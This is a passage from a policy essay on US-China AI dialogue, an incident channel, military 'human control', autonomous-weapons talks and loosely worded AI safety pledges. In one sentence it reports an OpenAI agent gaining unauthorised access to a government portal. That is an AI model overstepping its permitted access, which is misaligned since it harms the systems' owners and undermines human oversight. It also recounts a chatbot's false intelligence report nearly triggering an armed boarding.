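The two governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and said in the same answer that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both governments can accept the published clause because it commits them only to exchanging views, so Chinese officials can describe a meeting as a step towards global rules while American officials describe it as a substitute for them.

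Their leaders also sounded different. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi called for keeping AI development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which quotes both leaders. A government could hold both positions if it thought humans already had enough control, but Xi did not say they had.

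The commerce ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in an earlier round of AI talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated AI mainly as a security risk, while China seemed to value the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship. The new structure looks closer to the Chinese idea, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The two governments extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months, so they have to negotiate again in January.

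The AI clauses don't mention American limits on selling advanced chips to China, the dispute that matters most to both countries' developers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended leaving them out in July, to keep the talks on technical risks that both sides share. Leaving chips out probably made the talks possible. It also suited Washington, which can change its export rules without China's consent, and the Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November.

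### What counts as an incident?

Neither government's text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that Bessent and He discussed such a system on 20 September. A "national security" threshold has little effect until the governments agree who decides whether an incident has reached it. Huxiu calls this the main unsettled point and says that China does not want one side to control the definition. This is a commentator's account of the Chinese position, but the problem is also clear from the governments' texts.

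Huxiu also retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

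If the channel had already existed, Washington could have argued that nothing had happened, because the analyst caught the error in time. Beijing would surely have wanted to know that American forces had nearly boarded its ship because of a chatbot's mistake. If the country that made the error decides what to report, it will be tempted to keep embarrassing near misses to itself, but if the other country decides, it can ask only about incidents it has heard of. An agreed list of example incidents, including near misses, would reduce both problems.

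Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent's suggested subjects for future talks include autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These could be the start of a list, but neither would cover the cargo ship case, in which an analyst asked a chatbot for help and received a false answer.

The governments also need to settle what a warning must contain. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing quickly that no American official had ordered the intrusion. But a government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so Beijing would have wanted evidence, such as the agent's logs. OpenAI might have refused to share the logs, and they might also have revealed how its model works.

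In mid-November the alert system was still not operating, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Bessent had said that the two sides would use that month's talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and to share methods of testing advanced systems. The September promise to "establish" a channel had no deadline, so neither government had broken it.

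### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

The two countries had agreed on something more definite two years earlier. When President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They issued no joint document, but each government included the point in its own written account, so neither can easily deny it.

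The Lima statement bars a computer from ordering a nuclear launch, but not from detecting what look like incoming missiles, estimating where they will land and recommending a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally control the launch while depending on the machine for almost everything he knew. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* had already gone further, promising to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match that promise, but at Lima China accepted only human control of the launch decision itself.

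Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent described the result on CNBC in three different ways, all reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

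VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi did not mention weapons in that sentence, and he was making a proposal, whereas Bessent was describing something both men had accepted. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

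The next table compares the wordings. Neither government has given examples, so the answers are inferences from the ordinary meaning of the words.

| Case | Lima, 2024 | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Xinhua: "under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear launch by itself | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
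| A drone loses radio contact, then picks and destroys a truck | Does not apply | Forbids it | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Unclear |
| A warship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Does not apply | Forbids it if read strictly | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Unclear |
| A commander launches 1,000 drones, which choose their own targets | Does not apply | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Allows it | Unclear |

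Bessent's first wording is probably too broad to be what the leaders meant. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may be too slow, and the leaders are unlikely to have agreed to give these up in a conversation. A lawyer could argue that the wording allows the guns because the sailor who switched one on was "involved", but by the same argument, the officer who launched the drone was also involved.

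The second and third wordings differ in the last row. A human decision begins the operation by launching the 1,000 drones, but the drones make all the choices after that. This case is realistic, since on 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The United States could keep that command much more easily under Bessent's third wording than under his first.

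Xinhua's wording is the hardest to apply because it could mean that a soldier approves each shot, that an engineer can shut a system down, or that a government regulates the whole industry. China could therefore endorse it sincerely without changing any of its weapons.

An official can also satisfy a requirement for human involvement by pressing a button without having time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. He warned that unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If so, "involved" may be the vaguest word in Bessent's account, though "major" has received most of the attention.

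### What would "meaningful human control" require?

The same argument has gone on for much longer in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. The British organisation Article 36 had popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments and campaigners took it up.

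In the phrase "meaningful human control", "human control" could refer to several specific arrangements. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks, and it destroys ten in a minute. On the strictest reading, a person must examine each tank and approve each strike. On a looser reading, the drone may choose its targets while a person watches and can stop it, though at that speed the person has six seconds per tank. On the loosest reading, it is enough that engineers tested the drone properly and the commander limited it to tanks, in a certain area, for a certain time. The word "meaningful" adds vagueness, since people who accepted the second arrangement could still disagree about whether six seconds was enough.

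The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to send a drone even if nobody can control it afterwards. China used a definition to similar effect. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its position paper defined such weapons by five features, including that no human could intervene at any stage and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside the definition. China could therefore support the ban and still develop most of the weapons that campaigners wanted banned.

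In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". A state could claim to follow them whether it relied on careful design and testing or required an officer to approve every shot. A government that accepts the principle about responsibility cannot excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the software, but no principle prohibits any particular weapon.

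### How consensus rewards loose wording

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. This favours loose wording. In a hypothetical case where each of 120 states independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a clause, the clause has about a 30 per cent chance of passing. If softer wording cuts each state's chance of objecting to 0.1 per cent, the clause's chance of passing rises to about 89 per cent. In practice, governments influence one another, and a few military powers are much more likely to object than the rest. Drafters therefore have to satisfy the most reluctant of those powers, however many other states want a stricter rule.

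In 2023 the members asked the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while opponents could expect a political declaration or nothing at all. The wording deferred both the content of the rule and the decision on whether to have a binding one. Later drafts in the group referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with its rival, "control", and left the amount of either to depend on the circumstances.

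The group was to report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. Earlier that month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said autonomous weapons were politically unacceptable and states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). He had been urging states since 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty could block negotiations on one. Both sides can accept another round of talks more easily, because supporters can hope it will lead to a treaty and opponents can expect to block one again.

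Supporters of a ban could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution calling for further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Governments frustrated by the consensus rule negotiated separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have much clearer prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also set a stricter rule for its signatories without binding the states with the most advanced weapons. Until some treaty exists, each state may build any autonomous weapon that the existing laws of war allow, which favours the states already building them.

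### Is a promise to meet again worth anything?

A sceptic could find plenty of evidence that rivalry reduces these texts to promises of further meetings. The Chinese government described a session in Geneva in May 2024 as the "first meeting" of an AI dialogue with the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander write that this effort stalled. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue. The governments established one in September, and China's commerce ministry again counted a session as the first. The two governments had therefore started an AI dialogue twice in 28 months, and their leaders could announce it each time.

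MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an exchange of technical practice with nothing to negotiate, so they would not regard the modesty of the talks as a failure. They want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries should set up a channel before a crisis makes one necessary. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

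The maritime talks also show how a channel can fail. China cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Either government could also withdraw from an AI channel in protest, and would be most likely to do so when relations are worst.

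Even so, the case for the channel is stronger than the case for more talks in Geneva. If American forces had boarded the cargo ship, the United States could have used a call to explain the mistake and answer China's doubts about whether it was one, without the two countries agreeing on how anyone should build or test AI. In Geneva, a state that wants to keep its autonomous weapons benefits from every further year of discussion. But a channel helps only if somebody answers, and in November the United States and China had yet to put theirs into operation. They could test it by reporting a harmless fault to each other every month, without having to define an incident or agree about human control.

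## What does deferral cost, and who pays?

Every year that the talks in Geneva leave the question open may harm the people who might become targets of autonomous weapons. The calculation for Alder and Birch left out harm to outsiders because it counted only what the two companies would lose in a quarrel. It was also based on the assumption that a loosely worded clause does no harm until a forcing event, and there is some evidence against that.

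### Do parties neglect loosely worded duties?

Negotiators who cannot agree on a firm duty often accept a loose one and hope that it will achieve something. Researchers find it hard to test whether it does, because negotiators tend to save loose wording for the most difficult duties. If governments then neglect those duties, the cause may be the wording or the difficulty.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoided this problem by studying an agreement whose drafters chose the wording almost by accident. The Paris Principles describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent agency that monitors the government's conduct. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in October 1991, and only a few of them represented governments. Four participants drafted the Principles behind the scenes, and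 the meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed them unchanged in 1993, so governments had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked. The drafters also knew little about the ombudsman offices common in Latin America, so they tended to word typical features of those offices weakly or leave them out.

Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that such an institution might have. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly, mostly with the word "shall", and nine weakly, mostly with "may", and omit the other five. The firmly worded safeguards do not seem to have been easier to adopt than the weakly worded ones. Institutions founded before the meeting had, on average, 63 per cent of the safeguards that were later worded firmly and 64 per cent of those later worded weakly. Experts rated the difficulty of each safeguard on a five-point scale, and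 the two groups averaged 2.54 and 2.53.

The wording strongly affected the institutions that countries founded after the meeting. The probability that a country adopted a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. In authoritarian states, the probabilities were 0.42 and 0.81. Countries were no more likely to adopt a weakly worded safeguard than an omitted one.

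Linos and Pegram then compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The table gives the probability that an institution had a safeguard of each kind.

| Type of state | Wording | Founded before Paris | Founded after Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Firm | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Democracies | Weak | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Authoritarian states | Weak | 0.64 | 0.44 |

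After the Principles recommended some safeguards in weak language, those safeguards became much rarer in authoritarian states. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments wanted credit for following the Principles but feared a powerful monitor, so they adopted what critics could easily check and did less about the rest. Birch could do the same. Suppose it has ten safety staff, five preparing incident reports and five working with evaluators. If the pledge is strict about reports and vague about evaluators, Birch might move three people from working with evaluators to preparing reports. Its evaluators would then get less help than before the pledge.

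This comparison is more tentative than the first, as Linos and Pegram acknowledge, because the two groups contain different countries. It also covers only 30 authoritarian states, 21 of which founded their institutions after Paris, so the "before" figures for these states rest on nine countries.

Chile shows how a government can use weak wording in a standard. Campaigners wanted the human rights institution that Chile created in 2009 to have the power to hear complaints from individuals, as human rights offices elsewhere in Latin America could. A government minister replied that the Paris Principles did not make this power indispensable, and the institution opened without it.

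The study mostly compares "shall" with "may", so it bears more directly on optional duties than on vague ones such as "appropriate weight". The nearest parallel for AI companies is the December statement on the White House accord, under which each company must hire an auditor but only "aim to" have its board committee meet. If AI companies behave like these governments, they will hire their auditors on time and put off the committee meetings. But the Paris Principles are an unusual agreement, and Linos and Pegram doubt that their finding about weak wording applies equally well to texts that the parties negotiated.

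Negotiators can also answer that a firm clause was never available. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser. In their study, weak clauses and silence had about the same effect, which gives negotiators little reason to prefer silence if it is the only alternative to a weak clause. It also gives Alder good reason not to concede much for a weak clause. If Birch offers the word "appropriate" in return for a real concession on incident reports, Alder should probably refuse.

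### Did AI companies keep precise promises better?

The closest evidence about AI companies concerns promises that the Biden administration obtained from them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed eight promises, ranging from security tests before release to research on the social risks of AI. Seven companies accepted them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later.

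Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83, Anthropic at 80 and Apple at 13.

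| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

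The 92 per cent includes companies that got full scores because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent. For protecting weights, the paper gives 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one part of the paper and a full score in another.

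Vague promises are easier to satisfy than specific ones, so companies' higher scores on them don't necessarily show that they kept them better. The commitment on social risks, which includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", is among the vaguest and averaged 55 per cent. The much more specific promise to offer rewards for reporting flaws averaged 34 per cent. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

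The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted vague wording. Twelve companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research", but only two got it for "empowering trust and safety teams". Both phrases are vague, but for the second the researchers required evidence that a company had such a team and had given it adequate resources or real authority. A less demanding definition would have raised scores without any change in what the companies did.

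The study also cannot separate the effect of a promise's wording from the difficulty of keeping it, which Linos and Pegram could do, so it does not establish whether precise promises work better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Protecting model weights costs money, and a company that does it well may say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. That company would score zero because the researchers counted only published evidence.

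It is better evidence of how hard vague promises are to judge. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments, and unclear wording was one of the main reasons. They worked together from the same rubric and had no stake in the answers, whereas Alder and Birch would have to interpret their clause with a product launch depending on it.

### Who gains from the delay?

While a rule is undecided, the default usually favours one side, as it favoured Israel and the IRA. Delay can also make the eventual decision harder to carry out. According to a New York Review of Books review of a book on compromise, people gradually came to accept a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians, while officially encouraged settlement on the West Bank made it harder to achieve.

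Birch could benefit from delay in the same way. On the day of release, the joint committee could block its model without taking it away from any users. A year later, the model might have a million users and run the appointment systems of 50 hospitals, and committee members who would have voted to block it might hesitate to withdraw it. Birch would then have got its way on this model without persuading anyone, which gives it a reason to be slow in arranging meetings.

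However, Birch could have released the model without any pledge. If the talks had collapsed, each company would still have made its own decisions, and Alder would have had no incident reports. The default does Alder extra harm only if Alder could otherwise have won a veto, or if signing prolongs the delay or makes the default worse. Signing could well prolong the delay, since the reports ease the pressure to concede, and the Kansas-Nebraska Act shows that a deferral can make the default worse for one side.

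A deferral can also protect the weaker side while the question stays open. In an essay for The New Republic, Sunstein describes a 1999 case in which Israel's Supreme Court considered the treatment of terrorism suspects. The security service had shaken them violently, tied them to chairs for long periods and deprived them of sleep. The court declined to decide whether the law could ever permit this, saying, "We do not take any stand on this matter at this time." But it held that the executive could not use these methods on its own authority, so they were unlawful unless the legislature approved them.

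The court could impose that default, but rivals have to agree on theirs. If Alder proposed that no company release a model over an evaluator's objection until the committee decided, Birch would see that Alder was asking for the evaluator's veto itself.

Sunstein also explains that leaving a question open is most harmful when people have to plan ahead or make many decisions quickly, and when rule-makers have good reason to be confident in their rules. AI developers plan expensive training months in advance and release models often, so they need to know whether an evaluator can block a release. But evaluators' methods are still developing, so rule-makers have much less reason to be confident about how far to trust them. Sunstein was writing about courts, but here his first condition seems to favor setting a rule now, while the second seems to favor waiting.

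### Can a loose text pass for a standard?

The 2023 White House text put its first promises under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". Under that heading, companies promised to test models before release and to share information about risks, but not to hold back a model that failed its tests. Someone who read only the heading could reasonably have believed that unsafe models would stay off the market.

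The version that companies accepted in July 2023 was also narrower than it looked. According to Wang and colleagues, it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their word, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the "illusion" of significant action even if the company changes nothing.

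Some companies made generous claims about their own records. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues thought the promise required more than public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Governments can also make such claims. Chile's president said that the country's new human rights institution adhered strictly to the Paris Principles. That was a fair description, although the institution could not hear complaints from victims.

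Sometimes the main purpose may be to appear to act. *Deflective Cooperation*, an article on Cold War arms control, argues that states create face-saving institutions when they are under social pressure to act but disagree about whether the institution is a good idea. AI companies are under similar public pressure and also disagree in private. If a pledge reassures voters, they may press legislators less, and the companies' own judgment will remain the only standard for longer.

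None of these sources measured what the public believed, so the harm is plausible but unproven. Public pledges can also help critics. Wang and colleagues needed such pledges to score 16 companies on their promises, and they cite research that found a similar index of technology and telecommunications companies gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

The companies could avoid much of the confusion by stating in the text that they disagree. Alder and Birch could write, "The parties have not agreed whether an evaluator may block a release." This would not weaken either side's legal or bargaining position, and it would be as open as the Israeli court was. It would also undercut the display of agreement at the signing, which may be why such sentences are rare.

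### A bargain at other people's expense

Suppose that the probability of a forcing event is q = 0.15 and that the companies learn nothing by waiting, so I = 0. By deferring, each company avoids an expected loss of 4 from failed talks and accepts an expected loss of 3 from a later quarrel. Each therefore gains 1, for a combined gain of 2.

The deal also affects outsiders, such as the customers of a hospital's software supplier or people whose bank accounts a misused model might empty. In this example, the incident reports are worth 5 to them because shared warnings prevent some accidents. Deferral saves the talks from a 40 per cent chance of collapse, so outsiders gain 0.4 × 5 = 2. But a forcing event would do them 30 worth of harm, so they also lose 0.15 × 30 = 4.5. On balance outsiders lose 2.5, and the total for everyone is −0.5. The companies sign a deal that does more harm than good,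 even though both are right to think that it benefits them.

| Probability of a forcing event (q) | Both companies | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +6 | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| 0.10 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 0.15 | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The companies prefer to defer whenever the probability q is below 0.2. Outsiders would want them to defer only when q is below about 0.07, and deferral is worthwhile for both groups combined only when q is below about 0.14. When q is between about 0.14 and 0.2, the companies have a reason to sign an agreement to defer that leaves the world as a whole worse off.

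These figures assume, as the original formula did, that failed talks would remove the danger. Suppose instead that Birch would release the model even if talks failed. At q = 0.15, the companies then gain 4.4 from deferral instead of 2, and outsiders lose 0.7 instead of 2.5. Deferral becomes a net gain of 3.7, though outsiders are still worse off.

Under this second assumption, the companies could compensate outsiders, for example by paying 1 into a fund for victims, and still be better off, but they don't need to if nobody can make them. Under the first assumption, a law making the two companies split the outsiders' loss of 30 would raise each company's expected loss from 3 to 5.25. That is more than the 4 each gains by saving the talks, so they would want to settle the evaluator question before signing.

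Each unit of loss also counts equally in the totals, no matter who bears it. A reader who thinks an injury to a patient matters more than an equal loss of profit should give the outsiders' column more weight.

### What the defence of compromise covers

A deal that leaves some people worse off is not automatically wrong to sign. Gutmann and Thompson (2010), two political theorists, defend compromise because refusing it protects the status quo, even when nearly everyone agrees that something has to change. They think politicians need one mindset for campaigning, in which they stand on principle and mistrust opponents, and another for governing, in which they adapt their principles and respect opponents enough to work with them. They argue that constant campaigning is the trouble in American politics.

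Their most successful example is the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Democrats wanted to close loopholes that benefited the rich, and in return accepted a cut in the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent. Republicans wanted lower rates and gave up $30 billion a year in deductions. The law fell well short of both parties' principles, but its supporters believed it was better than the existing law.

In the tax deal, both parties gave up something on the disputed subject itself, and Gutmann and Thompson treat mutual sacrifice as part of the definition of compromise. By that standard, a vague evaluator clause is barely a compromise, because Alder and Birch both keep their original positions. A veto limited to the gravest dangers would be much closer to the tax deal. The argument about the status quo also counts against deferral, since an undecided clause leaves each company in charge of its own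 releases, just as failed talks would. The defence of compromise applies better to the pledge as a whole, if the incident reports are a real improvement.

The tax reform began with experts meeting secretly in the Treasury, and it was not an election issue. Concessions were harder to win on the 2010 health care reform, which was an election issue, even within the Democratic Party. AI executives might likewise concede more in private than in front of reporters, but the people who stand to lose 30 would not be in the room.

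### When is a compromise rotten?

The philosopher Avishai Margalit also thinks that most political compromises are good, but he makes an exception for rotten ones, which *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit, 2009) defines as agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime. He means a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat humans as humans. He believes that such a regime attacks the foundation of morality, which is that people owe something to each other simply because they are human. He therefore argues that negotiators must refuse a rotten compromise whatever the consequences, even if it would bring peace. Other bad compromises are only "shabby", and negotiators may sometimes accept them for the sake of peace.

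Slavery is a leading example because it was both cruel and humiliating, and racial slavery also degraded people for their race. The US Constitution never used the word "slave", but it allowed the importation of slaves to continue until 1808 and required that people who escaped to free states be returned to their owners. Margalit does not excuse the framers as men of their time, because a significant number of people in or near their society already supported abolition, which made it what he calls a live option. He recognises that many Americans saw the Union as a great moral achievement, but he concludes that the compromise on slavery was "a cockroach in the soup" rather than a fly in the ointment.

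Margalit's rule forbids agreeing to maintain an inhuman regime even where refusal would free nobody, so it applies even if slavery would probably have continued in the South had the framers refused to compromise. Readers who care most about what happened to the enslaved people may feel that this puts too much weight on the framers' moral innocence. The rule is also less absolute than it sounds. A review in Commonweal notes that Margalit regards compromise with Stalin as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, although he considers both regimes inhuman.

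An agreement can also be rotten because of who signs it. Margalit thinks the main thing wrong with the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, was that Hitler signed it. Foreword Reviews' *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* points out that he does not think excluding the Czechoslovak diplomats from the talks made it rotten. Likewise, excluding outsiders from an AI agreement may be unfair, but it would not make the agreement rotten.

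Margalit was not writing about AI, but his definition suggests that an AI agreement would be rotten only if it helped create or preserve a system that treated some group cruelly and as less than human. One reckless release would not be enough, even if it killed people. Following his account of the framers, the signatories would be to blame only if they could realistically have refused to support that system.

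Suppose one government uses AI to find members of an ethnic minority and send them to camps, and a second government supplies the chips. They sign a safety pact that leaves the domestic use of AI to future talks and guarantees the chip supply until then. The pact would still be impermissible, because the guaranteed chips would keep the camps running while the question stayed open. A pact that only let the two governments warn each other about accidents would be different, since it would do nothing to maintain the camps. Margalit is also less certain about deals made under coercion. When asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said a deal might be permissible if the weapons amounted to a threat.

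None of the AI texts signed so far comes close to meeting Margalit's definition. But that is little reason to approve of them, because the definition covers cruelty and humiliation but not carelessness. Two companies could knowingly gamble with millions of lives, and their agreement might still count only as shabby under his test.

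## Does naming a later decider and a date work better than vague words?

Deferring a question harms outsiders less if somebody settles it before an accident happens. Alder and Birch's delegation clause therefore looks better than their vague one, because it names a committee and a date, while "appropriate weight" leaves the question open permanently. Some statistical evidence from constitutions supports this preference, but it is weaker than it first appears, and several deferrals that named a decider and a date still failed.

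### Do constitutions with delegation clauses last longer?

The constitutions that Ginsburg and Dixon studied left an average of 2.29 of the 120 matters to ordinary law. El Salvador's 1944 constitution left the most, 18. (The article's tables show 577 constitutions with at least one such clause, while its text gives 579.) Ginsburg and Dixon also tested whether constitutions with more of these clauses lasted longer, allowing for differences in democracy, wealth, ethnic divisions and several other factors.

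The result is a hazard ratio. A constitution's hazard is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, compares this with a married couple's risk of divorce. A ratio of 1 means that two groups face the same risk, and a ratio below 1 means that the first group's risk is lower. The ratio was 0.95 for each additional delegation clause, so the hazard was 5 per cent lower. The reduction is small for one clause but larger for several. The following figures assume that a constitution with no such clauses has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year.

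| Delegation clauses | Chance of ending in a given year | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 38% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 44% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 54% |

Judging by the estimate's standard error, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.91 and 0.99, which would put the 20-year figure for four clauses between 37 and 50 per cent. The model also assumes that every clause has the same proportional effect, although Ginsburg and Dixon suspect that a constitution that defers too much may end sooner.

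The study measured vagueness by dividing the number of words in a constitution by the number of topics it covered, out of a list of 92, and counted constitutions with fewer words per topic as vaguer. This measure had no statistically significant relation to how long a constitution lasted. The study suggests that drafters use vague words mainly to save the effort of reaching agreement, which ends once the text is signed, whereas delegation also helps limit the harm from wrong decisions, which can grow for decades. Vague words also tend to leave questions to courts, which may know less about a policy than a legislature does.

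Ginsburg and Dixon warn that this second result may be an artifact of their simplified model, since an earlier and fuller one found that more detailed constitutions lasted longer. Their ratio for detail, 1.79, also had a standard error so large that the true figure could be anything from about 0.3 to 10. We therefore can't tell from the model whether vagueness helps a constitution, harms it or makes no difference.

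Words per topic is also a poor guide to vagueness. "An outside evaluator may block the release of a model" is clear and has ten words. Alder and Birch's clause about "appropriate weight" is vaguer but has fifteen, so it would rank as less vague by this measure.

### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

Drafters who trust their legislature are more likely to leave decisions to it, and a country with a trusted legislature is probably less likely to discard its constitution. Trust could therefore explain both the delegation clauses and the constitution's long life. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions, but Ginsburg and Dixon left such shocks out of their model. If peaceful countries happened to use more delegation clauses, their constitutions would last longer even if the clauses had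 no effect.

Region could mislead in the same way. Latin American constitutions had the fewest delegation clauses, averaging 1.68 against 5.15 in the Middle East and North Africa. Latin American countries have also replaced their constitutions unusually often for many other reasons. The model accounts for how long each country's earlier constitutions lasted, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this problem.

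Even if the clauses prolong a constitution's life, most of them concern less contentious matters than an evaluator's veto. The most common subject was who qualifies for citizenship, which can be bitterly contested, but legislators' salaries came fourth, and the list also included judges' retirement age. Drafters leave salaries to later laws because inflation would make any fixed figure wrong, and few people would bring down a constitution over pay. The count also does not separate clauses that set a date from those that only name a decider, so it provides little evidence about whether dates help.

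Courts may also make vague wording more workable. Common law countries, where judges have more freedom to develop the law, used about 40 per cent fewer delegation clauses than otherwise similar countries. Ginsburg and Dixon infer that drafters who trust judges have less need to name another decider. Companies that sign a voluntary pledge usually have no judge to rely on. This is a better argument for naming a decider than the hazard ratio.

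### Brazil's plebiscite and its missing laws

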